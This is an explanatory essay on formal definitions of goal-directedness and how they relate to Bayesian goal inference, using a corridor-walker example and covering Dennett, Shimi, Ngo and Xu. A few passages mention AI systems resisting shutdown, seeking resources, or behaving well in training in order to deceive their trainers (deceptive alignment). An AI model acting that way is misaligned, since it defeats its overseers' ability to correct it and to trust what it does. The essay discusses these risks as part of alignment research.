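# Formal Definitions of Goal-Directedness and Their Relation to Bayesian Goal Inference

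## Goals, policies and Bayesian inference

A system is goal-directed when a goal it pursues explains its behaviour or its inner workings. A chess program moves its pieces to win, and a mouse in a maze turns towards the cheese, but few people would say that a stone rolling downhill is trying to reach the bottom. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have tried to define this difference formally. Some definitions list properties that a goal-directed system must have, while others compute a number from the system's behaviour.

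Many of these definitions assign a weight to each goal in a set of possible goals. These weights resemble the probabilities in Bayesian goal inference, where an observer infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, but a weight need not express anyone's belief about which goal a particular agent has. A small example is enough to introduce the tools needed to tell the two apart.

### A walker in a corridor

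A walker stands in the middle of a long corridor and moves one square left or right at each step. Place A is at the left end and place B is at the right end. The walker's goal is to reach either A or B. At each step, it moves toward its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1.

The corridor is the walker's environment. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation given the history, which is the record of everything the system has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each of the system's actions after each history. The policy of a walker bound for A gives the same probabilities in every square: 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.

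Often the whole history isn't needed. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the state contains all the relevant information about the present situation. The model consists of the states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the rewards or costs. Here the state is the square the walker occupies. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, point out that golf can also be modelled as an MDP: the state includes the ball's position and the current score, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke has a cost of one.

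A utility function, which assigns scores to outcomes or histories, is the usual way to represent a goal formally. For a walker bound for A, it might assign 1 to arriving at A and 0 to anything else. A function that assigns scores step by step is usually called a reward function. Baker and colleagues, for instance, give their agents a small negative reward for every move until they arrive, so a rational agent takes the shortest route. A utility function can depend only on where the walker is or on the whole history, including every step the walker took. The triviality problem described below depends on this difference.

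### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work starts from a philosophical account of when talk of goals is justified. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore its make-up and assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, then predict that it will act to further its goals given its beliefs.

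The third strategy, the intentional stance, is useful for predicting a chess opponent's moves. A typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and an observer who assumes that the opponent wants to win can concentrate on those few. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively, and that there is nothing more to having them. On this view even a thermostat has beliefs and desires, as a degenerate case.

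Dennett's first statement of the view, *Intentional Systems* (1971), suggests that whether something is an intentional system depends on who is predicting it, since it counts as one only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could calculate every human movement from physics alone would have no use for beliefs and desires, so it would seem that from their point of view people have none. Dennett replied in 1981 that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond to all of them in almost the same way. Only someone who describes the broker's act as an order can see what they have in common. On this view, observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

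### Bayes' rule for goals

Dennett's recipe runs from goals to behaviour. An observer who has seen the behaviour and wants to know the goal has to run it backwards, and Bayes' rule does exactly that. In the form that Baker and colleagues use, leaving the environment implicit, it reads:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal)

The bar means "given" and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The first factor, P(goal), is the prior, the probability the observer gives to each goal before seeing anything. The second factor comes from the choice model, the assumption about how an agent with a given goal acts, including how often it errs. The left-hand side is the posterior.

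Suppose an observer thinks A and B equally likely and then sees the walker take one step left. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of that step gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives a posterior of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. An observer who had started with only 0.2 on A would have ended at about 0.69. The observer can also predict the next step by averaging over the goals, weighted by the posterior. After one step left, the first observer expects another with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

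Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is calculated in bits as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all the options. Equal priors over two goals have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which a second step left reduces to about 0.1. Certainty about the goal would reduce it to zero. It is important to specify which distribution an entropy describes, because the walker's choice between left and right, for a fixed goal, is also split 0.9 to 0.1 and also has an entropy of 0.47 bits. That entropy measures the randomness of the walker's policy, and further observation does not reduce it.

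The prior determines which goals are candidates as well as how much weight each one gets. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how one could tell whether a system is directed at a goal or at a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match or winning it within a certain number of minutes. In the corridor, "reach A" and "reach A within an hour" call for the same steps while there is plenty of time. Each step toward A therefore supports both goals equally, and only the prior can rank them.

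The choice model is just as much an assumption. Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy model, in which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise errs at random. The walker fits this model with ε = 0.1. Baker and colleagues use a softmax model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so a higher β means a more consistent agent. If the right step is worth one unit more than the wrong one, a β of about 2.2 gives the walker's 0.9 probability of taking the right step. The models agree in a corridor with two moves but differ when there are several wrong moves, because softmax makes worse mistakes less likely, while the ε-greedy model makes all mistakes equally likely.

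Observation cannot settle which choice model is right. A walker that wants B but takes the wrong step nine times in ten behaves exactly like a walker that wants A and takes the right step nine times in ten. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that, in general, a policy does not split uniquely into a goal and a way of planning for it. Even a reasonable simplicity prior does not distinguish the true split from others that would serve the agent's real preferences badly. They conclude that the observer must add assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. The posterior of 0.9 for A rests on one such assumption, that the walker is usually competent.

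### Which goal, and whether there is one

So far we have assumed that the walker has a goal. Bayes' rule as stated cannot test this assumption, because dividing by the total makes the probabilities of the candidate goals sum to one even if the walker tosses a coin at every step.

The missing information is in the total, which is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the candidate goals, each weighted by its prior. The total measures how well the hypothesis "the walker has one of these goals" predicted the behaviour. Dividing it by the probability of the same behaviour under a rival account without goals gives the Bayes factor, which measures the evidence for agency. Values above 1 favour a goal, and values below 1 favour the rival. The Bayes factors for the walker's first few steps, with even priors and a fair coin as the rival, are as follows.

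| Steps seen | Probability if goal is A | Probability if goal is B | Average over goals | Probability under coin | Evidence for agency | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Left, left | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.99 |
| Left, right | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Left, left, right | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.36 | 0.9 |

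A single step left raises the observer's probability for goal A from 0.5 to 0.9, but it is no evidence that the walker has a goal, because a coin flip was just as likely to produce it. In the last row, after left, left, right, the observer's probability for A is again 0.9, but the behaviour is now evidence against the walker having either goal. An observer can therefore be fairly sure which goal a system has, if it has one, while doubting that it has any.

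The choice of rival matters too. Against a rival that always steps left, two steps left give a ratio of 0.41, which favours the rival. Orseau and colleagues, who compare agents with a broad class of simple mechanical devices, note that inferring an agent's intentions does not establish whether the system should be regarded as an agent. Baker and colleagues told their human participants that the moving dots on the screen were members of an intelligent alien species, so the participants did not have to decide whether the dots were agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction between inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from behaviour to identify the goal a system is optimising, and its own measure of the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal.

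### The triviality problem

The answer to the second question is always yes if we have enough freedom in choosing the goals. Dennett noticed this about the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the point in terms of utility functions. Coherence arguments hold that an agent that never acts against its own interests must behave as if it maximised expected utility, and some people had concluded from them that advanced AI would be goal-directed. Shah replied that, for whatever history occurs, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to all others. If the walker goes left, right, right, left, that sequence scores 1, the other fifteen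 possible sequences score 0, and the walker has achieved the maximum. A coin-tosser would also achieve the maximum under a function made to fit its own steps. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already used a related construction to prove that a reward function for well-behaved AI exists if good behaviour is possible at all. The proof collects the acceptable histories in a set and rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to that set. The paper warns that a learning system might be unable to represent such a function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

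*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The reply calls this argument technically sound and objects only that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but about what coherence arguments imply for advanced AI. Whoever is right about that, defining "goal-directed" as "maximises some utility function" does not distinguish goal-directed systems from others, because every system meets the definition.

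Dennett answered that the lectern's supposed desires yield no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stand still and he had tailored the desires to fit. The walker example allows a more exact version of this reply. Suppose there are sixteen candidate goals, one for each possible sequence of four steps, all with equal priors, and the walker never errs. Whatever steps it takes, one goal gives them a probability of 1 and the other fifteen give them 0, so the average over goals is 1/16. The coin also gives them 1/16. The evidence for agency is the ratio of these probabilities, which is exactly 1 and favours neither hypothesis. But if the observer may pick the best-fitting goal after the event instead of averaging, that goal gives the observed steps a probability of 1, and even steps chosen by coin toss appear to favour agency by sixteen to one.

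Any measure that looks for the best-fitting goal has to restrict the search. MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure uses the best fit, acknowledge that every deterministic policy would get the top score if the utility function could refer to the policy's own actions and were flexible enough. They avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the states of an MDP, and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. In Baker and colleagues' models, the prior penalises complex goals. A goal with many intermediate stops can fit any path closely, but it starts with a lower probability than a simple one. A reward function that is zero everywhere poses a different problem, because it makes all actions equally good and is therefore consistent with every behaviour. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) repeat this point from the early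 literature on inverse reinforcement learning.

Abel and colleagues conclude from such cases that whether a system is goal-directed depends on a frame of reference. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be seen as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock can be seen as aiming to roll downhill. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard also deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure, and take it to indicate only how well a formal model fits a system. The need for a further principle seems undeniable. It is less clear that this need removes much of Dennett's objectivity, because once someone has fixed the candidate goals, their priors, the choice model and the rival account, every observer who does the calculation gets 1.64 for the walker's two steps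 left.

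## Five properties of goal-directed systems

People's existing beliefs about goal-directed systems may supply a principle for deciding which goals a definition should count. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman examined these beliefs in a January 2021 review of AI alignment research and some philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. They found five recurring topics and derived from each a test for proposed definitions. They treat intuitions roughly as scientists treat experimental data. A definition should agree with intuitions in simple cases, and any disagreement there needs a good justification.

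Together, the tests do not define goal-directedness. When a newsletter summarised them as properties that should be true of any goal-directed system, Shimi objected that he and his co-authors had only extracted them from the literature, to force people who propose definitions to discuss them. Shimi and his co-authors do not all share all of the intuitions behind the tests. None of the tests requires a probability distribution over goals.

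### The five tests

The test about what goals are follows from the triviality problem. To pass it, a definition must count only some utility functions as goals or describe goals in some other way. Rohin Shah wanted "human well-being" to count and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but did not know how to draw the line in theory. Simplicity is one possible criterion. "Reach A" is short to state, whereas a utility function that rewards one exact sequence of a thousand coin tosses takes about as long to write down as the sequence itself. Dennett's intentional stance does badly on this test because it relies on the everyday notion of a desire and doesn't specify what can count as one.

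Explainability is the reason people talk about goals. Someone watching AlphaGo, the Go program, cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win. The review therefore proposes that a definition should include a way of explaining systems by their goals, and that the advantage of this explanation over a mechanical one should grow with goal-directedness. A footballer meets this criterion, but the ball does not, because Newton's laws and the kick account for its flight. ELIZA, an early chatbot that responded to keywords, does not meet it either. Its users grew attached to it, but a short description of its rules explains everything it did. Of the five properties, this one is closest to the evidence for agency in the corridor example, which also compares a goal with a rival account. The review leaves open what makes one explanation better than another, which might be accuracy, the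 amount of computation, or both.

Generalization means adapting behaviour to a changed environment. Psychologists have studied it for more than fifty years as the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. Habits are fast and take little effort, but they don't adapt when circumstances change. Suppose someone moves place A to the right end of the corridor. A walker that wants to reach A turns round, while a walker with a habit of going left carries on to the left. The test is whether generalization increases with goal-directedness.

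Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran this kind of check on GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in 300 mazes and open grids. The researchers then rotated, reflected or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which left the task equally hard. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. But when a grid contained a useless key and no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. That looks more like a habit of fetching keys than pursuit of the goal square, so the same system can handle one kind of change but not another.

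Far-sightedness is the least general of the five properties. Dennett and the neuroscientists call a system goal-directed even when it looks only a moment ahead, and Mark Xu dropped the property when he later rearranged the five. Alignment researchers care about it because of dangers such as a system that might seek resources or resist being switched off. These are useful steps towards almost any final goal (known as convergent instrumental subgoals), but only a system that considers later consequences has a reason to take them. The corresponding test is that the timescale of a system's goals should increase with goal-directedness. An assistant that cares only about what its supervisor wants right now scores low. This seems to test for dangerous goal-directedness more than for goal-directedness in general, and the review says that the intuition need not apply outside alignment.

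The last topic is competence, which the review splits in two. Ideal accomplishment is how well a system can achieve its goal, such as whether it can win at chess and against how wide a range of opponents. Efficiency is how quickly or with how few resources it achieves the goal, such as the number of moves it needs to win. Goal-directedness requires only a minimum of ideal accomplishment. A weak chess player wants to win just as a strong one does but has different beliefs about the position. If a player is so bad that the moves look random, however, an observer cannot tell what the goal is. Efficiency, by contrast, should rise with goal-directedness, because Dennett's stance involves predicting behaviour by assuming that the system acts rationally.

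The quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor, is a possible counterexample to the claim about efficiency. It picks an action at random from, say, the best 10% it can find, rather than taking the best one. The aim is to achieve the goal without the side effects of extreme optimisation. If the design works, a quantilizer is less efficient than a maximiser but arguably no less directed at its goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, raise a different objection, that Shimi's group, among others, equates goal-directedness with task performance. They define goal-directedness instead as a system's propensity to use its capabilities for a given goal. Their measure takes the system's average score, subtracts the score of random actions, and divides by the same difference for a system that makes full use of the same capabilities.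 Suppose random stacking of blocks gives towers of 15 cm, a perfect builder reaches 18 cm, and a builder with poor measuring skills could reach 17 cm by doing its best. If that builder averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75, although it has covered only half the distance to perfection. Most of the eight language models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they did not measure the blocks enough times. The objection is a little unfair to the review, which requires only a minimum of ideal accomplishment. It does apply to efficiency, at least when efficiency is judged against the best possible behaviour rather than the best that the system could manage.

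### Ngo's six criteria

Four months before the review, Ngo (2020) proposed his own list of properties in *AGI safety from first principles*. They describe what goes on inside an agent, and each is a matter of degree. A system counts as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of them.

| Criterion | What the system does | Nearest of the five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | None |
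| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | Explainability, indirectly |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes | Explainability, indirectly |
| Scale | Responds to effects over large distances and long times | Far-sightedness |
| Coherence | Works as a unified whole towards the plan it judges best | None |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | Generalization |

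None of the review's other sources treat self-awareness as a condition for goal-directedness, so Shimi and his co-authors left it out of their tests. Coherence has no counterpart either, though a system whose parts worked toward different ends would be hard to explain by one goal. Planning and consequentialism together amount to an internal search for good actions. Knowing that a system runs such a search can help predict its behavior, so these two properties are indirectly linked to explainability.

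The six criteria do not require that goals help anyone predict the system. They also omit efficiency, although according to the review it should follow from planning, consequentialism and flexibility. The list doesn't limit what can be a goal. Ngo addresses that separately by building goals out of the agent's own concepts, which may concern its thoughts or rules of conduct as well as outcomes in the world. The proposal is hard to apply as long as nobody can say precisely what a neural network's concepts are.

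The criterion of scale raises a problem that observers of behaviour also face. In a discussion of his list, Ngo imagined an AI that is rewarded for solving maths problems and never gets a chance during training to seize more computers. Its goal might be to solve maths problems by any means, or to solve them by thinking. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, so only the prior can favour one over the other, as with "reach A" and "reach A within an hour".

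The review objected that Ngo's list explains how goal-directedness arises but is less useful than Dennett's stance for predicting what a system will do. Ngo replied that it is more important to make predictions about systems that do not exist yet, based on how people will train them. He added that observed behaviour is a poor guide if a system may be behaving well only to deceive its trainers. The disagreement is partly about what a definition is for, a question Shimi had to return to later.

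More recent lists include the one in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria that divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. Its test for intentionality, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent, scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. A system scores 0 for purpose if it has no representation of a goal and only reacts. Flexibility and far-sightedness appear in these newer lists under other names, but the headings do not include a requirement that goals predict behaviour better than a mechanical account does.

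### From properties to formulas

Shimi next tries to turn the properties into numbers. He starts with a finite set of environments, all with the same possible observations and actions. Each is like an MDP without rewards, except that the system may observe only part of the state. The system is a program, π, that takes observations and returns actions. Shimi assumes that we can run it from every starting state in every environment, so we don't have to infer its behavior from a limited sample.

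A goal, g, is a function that maps each environment to the set of states to reach. To rule out trivial goals, Shimi requires that K(g) < K(π), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This excludes the goal of ending up wherever π ends up, because a program for that goal would have to contain a simulation of π and so could not be shorter than the shortest program for π.

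Every permitted goal then gets four numbers between 0 and 1.

- Complexity is 1 − 1/K(g), which is higher for goals that take longer to describe.
- Generalization is the share of starting states, averaged over environments, from which π reaches the goal. Shimi subtracts a correction for goals that random actions would soon reach anyway.
- Efficiency is the number of steps an optimal policy needs to reach the goal, divided by the number π needs, averaged over the cases in which π gets there.
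- Explainability measures how closely π's actions agree with those that a policy trained to reach the goal would favour. That policy need not be optimal, but it must do several times better than chance.

The fifth number measures how well the best simple program, one much shorter than π, predicts π's actions, so it depends on the system but not on any goal. Subtracting it from a goal's explainability gives a value between −1 and 1, which is positive when the goal explains the system better than the simple program does.

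Efficiency is the easiest of these properties to work out by hand. In one example, a corridor has five squares, numbered from the left, and place A is square 1. A program called the sweeper starts on any square except A and always walks to the right-hand wall, then back to the left.

| Starting square | Steps on the shortest route | Sweeper's steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
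| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The sweeper's average ratio in the first corridor is 0.52. In a second corridor, A is at square 5, and the programs can detect which end A is at. The sweeper goes directly to A there, with a ratio of 1 from every start, so its efficiency over both corridors is 0.76. A program that always goes left reaches A only in the first corridor, but its efficiency is 1 because the average excludes the cases in which it never reaches A.

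Generalization catches this. Before the correction, it is 0.5 for the program that always goes left and 1 for the sweeper. Yet the sweeper is no more interested in A than in anything else: it passes through every square, so it would score 1 for any destination in the corridor. Neither number is enough alone, which is why Shimi keeps all of them. (The example ignores the limit on complexity. Programs as short as these two would have hardly any permitted goals.)

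The result is a table of scores with one row per goal. The scores are not probabilities, since they need not sum to 1 across goals and several goals can score close to 1. The only averaging is over environments and starting states. Complexity is the closest thing to a prior, because Shimi wants to use it to judge which of two otherwise equal goals is more likely to emerge from training, but he does not turn it into a distribution. To name a single goal for a system, he suggests choosing one whose generalization is about twice the runner-up's. If no goal meets this condition, the system has no clear goal.

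Shimi called these numbers sufficient statistics, and the researcher John Wentworth objected. In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to some question. For example, the sample mean and variance of data from a normal distribution contain all the information the data provide about the distribution's parameters. Shimi had given no argument that his numbers keep everything relevant to goal-directedness.

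Wentworth also thought the formulas arbitrary. Explainability depends on the loss from taking π's action instead of the best one, as a fraction of the best one's value. If the two actions are worth 9 and 10, the loss is 0.1. Adding 90 to every value does not change which actions the goal favours, or by how much, but it reduces the loss to 0.01. A measure of how well a goal explains behaviour should not depend on an arbitrary constant. Shimi agreed after a private conversation. He compared his requirements to a set of equations with many solutions, of which he had picked one, and set out to find arguments that would leave only one. The review had described two proposals by other people as especially promising: explaining behaviour as utility maximisation, as Orseau and colleagues do, and a measure by Vanessa Kosoy that weighs success against complexity.

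### How to choose a definition

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, doubted the method of collecting requirements from what people say. He wanted a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. If none exists, he thought, that is good news, because the arguments are then wrong. Shah also would choose between definitions by how well they serve the argument about risk, though he saw some use for the five criteria in the search for definitions.

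Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no property makes the arguments work. People seem to mean a cluster of similar things by goal-directedness, so he preferred to make that cluster precise and then see whether the arguments hold, though he admitted that this was a bet. He had also tried starting from an argument, Stephen Omohundro's claim that AI systems would want to improve themselves. The only assumption he could find in it was that a goal-directed system does what helps it reach its goal, which was the idea he was trying to define.

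Ngo thought it was a mistake to search for one fundamental property. Nobody has a formal definition of tables or democracy, and he expected agency to be a similarly loose cluster of traits, from which researchers should pick the useful ones. Shimi accepted much of this, and later wrote that he had been wrong to reject Kokotajlo's approach, because applications do constrain the definition. For example, if people worry about goal-directed systems because they might seek power or resist shutdown, then systems with little goal-directedness should never do so. Unlike a general feeling about what goals are, this requirement gives researchers something to check.

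Shimi remained interested in behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he argues that people worry about a range of things a system might do, and that even a structural definition has to pick out internal structures that lead to them. But he rejects the view that only behaviour can show whether a system is goal-directed, and thinks that looking inside is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. A reader asked how any range of behaviour could be typical of goal-directed systems when such a system could imitate anything for a while in order to deceive. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to start pursuing its goal, or it would never achieve it. This is true, but it would not help an observer who has to decide before then.

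## Arranging the properties in levels

Looking inside a system helps only if the observer knows what to look for. Mark Xu proposed an answer in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (March 2021), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with guidance from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He arranged the review's five properties, as Shah had summarised them, once as questions about what a system does and once as questions about how it works.

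Xu calls a system behaviourally goal-directed when explanations that involve goals predict its actions better than other explanations do, and mechanistically goal-directed when they better predict its internal structure. The second definition roughly means that an observer can separate the system into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. Rajcic and Søgaard later organised their critique around the same distinction between behaviour and mechanism. They point out that both approaches start by modelling an agent as a node in a Bayesian network, a graph showing how random variables depend on one another.

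### An analogy with automata

Xu illustrates the division with finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, change state as they go, and then accept or reject the string. In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic one (NFA) may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any route ends in an accepting state. Every NFA has a DFA that accepts exactly the same strings, so no one can tell from inputs and outputs alone that a machine is an NFA.

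But the equivalent DFA can be much larger. An NFA that accepts strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1 needs only 11 states, because it can start a new branch at every 1 and follow it for nine more symbols. A DFA for the same task needs 1,024 states, because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols. Xu calls a machine behaviourally an NFA to the extent that it is simpler to describe as an NFA than as a DFA, and mechanistically an NFA if its transitions are nondeterministic. The 1,024-state machine is therefore behaviourally an NFA but mechanistically a DFA.

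Xu also states the behavioural half in terms of likelihood, saying that the machine's input-output mapping is more likely to be that of an NFA. "Simpler" and "more likely" are equivalent only for an observer with a simplicity prior, so the analogy already relies on an assumption about priors.

Shimi liked the analogy but did not see how anyone could build a nondeterministic mechanism. A real machine either follows fixed rules or chooses with certain probabilities. It could track every state the NFA might be in, but then it would be a DFA. Xu's other example avoids this difficulty. Someone who usually tells the truth is behaviourally honest, whereas mechanistic honesty requires caring about the truth. A swindler who is still building trust may therefore be behaviourally honest without being mechanistically honest.

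### The two trees

Xu's behavioural tree has two main branches, one about goals and one about competence.

- Explaining behaviour
  - A low-entropy distribution over possible goals
    - How the goals generalize
      - Whether they extend to a long time horizon
      - Whether they are large in scale
  - Enough competence to achieve those goals
    - How directly the system achieves its goal

The mechanistic tree has a similar shape.

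- Explaining internal structure
  - An explicit representation of the goal
    - What type of thing the goal is about
      - How abstract the concepts in it are
    - How complicated the goal is
  - An explicit process that optimizes for the goal
    - How much optimization power the process exerts
    - How much that power varies between environments (its robustness)

Some of the properties have different meanings in the trees than in the review. In the review, generalization meant a system's ability to adapt its behaviour when its environment changed. In the behavioural tree, goals generalize over longer times and larger scales, and adaptation to new environments appears in the mechanistic tree as robustness.

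The review's restriction on what can be a goal becomes a requirement that the observer's distribution over goals have low entropy, which is a different condition. An observer who puts equal weight on just two goals has a distribution with an entropy of 1 bit, while one who allows a thousand goals, puts 0.99 of the weight on one and spreads the rest evenly has a distribution with an entropy of only 0.18 bits. Low entropy also doesn't exclude trivial goals, since the entropy is zero if all the weight lies on the goal of producing exactly the steps that a coin-tosser happened to take.

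The mechanistic version of the restriction handles trivial goals better. Xu requires the part of the mechanism that holds the goal to be relatively compact, which excludes a goal that lists every step the system will take, much as Shimi's limit K(g) < K(π) does.

Efficiency is on both of Xu's lists. According to the mechanistic list, a more goal-directed system should pursue its goal more efficiently. Shimi asked, without elaborating, whether this should be the other way round. The claim has a problem as it stands, because a programmer can easily attach an explicit goal to a slow and clumsy search. The resulting system would pursue its goal badly, even though anyone who read the code could see what the goal was.

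### Far-sightedness as a single number

Xu leaves far-sightedness off the mechanistic list. He considers far-sighted agents more dangerous than near-sighted ones, but not more goal-directed. He notes that their mechanisms may differ only in a discount parameter, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward's value once for each step it has to wait.

Suppose a walker that plans its route can go two squares left to a reward of 1 or ten squares right to a reward of 10. With a discount parameter of 0.5, the left reward is worth 0.5² = 0.25 and the right one about 0.01, so the walker goes left. With a parameter of 0.9, the rewards are worth 0.81 and about 3.5, so the walker goes right. The two walkers have the same goal and the same planning process, and it would be odd to say that one is more goal-directed.

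Shimi had the opposite intuition. He saw far-sightedness as a property of internal structure more than of behaviour, and expected any mechanistically goal-directed system to have some of it. The example also gives him some support. Changing the parameter makes the walker far-sighted only because the walker already computes what will happen ten steps later. A program that reacts to its current square without predicting anything has no such parameter to change. The ability to take later consequences into account therefore seems structural, even if the weight they receive is only a setting.

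### From behaviour to mechanism

Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an observer cannot simply infer a system's mechanism from its behaviour. Xu offers seven conjectures about when this inference works. He intends them to hold only under certain assumptions, which might include sufficiently complicated goals and sufficiently diverse environments. Their numbering follows the trees.

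| Conjecture | If an agent or its goal … | … then | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is behaviourally goal-directed | the agent is also mechanistically goal-directed | How likely are mesa-optimizers, and does that depend on the goal? |
| 1a | tends to achieve its goal | it has explicit optimization | Can a collection of heuristics reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments? |
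| 1a1 | achieves its goal efficiently | it applies a lot of optimization power | How much optimization can heuristics store in advance? |
| 1a2 | achieves its goal reliably | it has a robust optimization mechanism | What does robustness mean for a mechanism? |
| 1b | appears to have a goal from a low-entropy distribution | it represents that goal explicitly | Are simple goals more likely to have explicit representations, or are they easier to approximate with heuristics? |
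| 1b1 | generalizes desirably | the goal consists of high-level concepts | What is the level of a concept, and which generalization is desirable? |
| 1b2 | is large in scale and has a long time horizon | the goal is simple | None |

A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself runs an optimization process. Xu says that conjecture 1b2 differs in kind from the others. He includes it because it helps in estimating the probability of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later.

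Conjecture 1 follows from 1a and 1b together, since they supply the explicit process and the explicit goal that the mechanistic tree requires. The conjectures below them are refinements, so 1a could still be true even if 1a1 turned out to be false because stored heuristics can be very efficient. All seven conjectures run in one direction only. Xu doesn't conjecture that a system with an explicit goal and an explicit search will behave as if it has a goal. A system with a poor enough search would not behave that way.

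The assumptions matter most for 1b. Someone who watches a program that always goes left may become almost certain that its goal is A, although the program contains no representation of A. Moving A would reveal this, so Xu's proviso about diverse environments is needed. Experiments are needed to test whether the conjectures hold for trained systems under such conditions.

Dennett had already separated the two sides of conjecture 1. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), he distinguished two empirical claims: that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, and that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. He considered the first beyond serious doubt, but held that people could accept it and still doubt the second. He also argued that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating an intentional system's behaviour.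 If so, nobody could test conjecture 1b by examining a mechanism alone, because they would have to interpret the behaviour to tell which part of the mechanism represented the goal.

### Two ways to solve a maze

Xu uses the example of a maze-solver to show how different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The solver may use a good set of heuristics or a depth-first search, which follows one passage to its end, returns to the last junction and tries the next passage, keeping a record of where it has been. Shimi replied that the two solvers might behave alike in the mazes used to train and test them, but would not in every maze. He thought the difference between their mechanisms would be irrelevant if they did behave alike in every possible situation.

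The left-hand rule for mazes illustrates his point. In any maze without loops, a walker that keeps its left hand on the wall takes the same steps as a depth-first search that always tries the leftmost passage first, so an observer who has seen only such mazes cannot tell which solver is being used. But if the walker starts beside a block of wall that is not connected to the rest, it can circle the block forever, while the search detects that it has returned to a square it has already recorded and tries something else.

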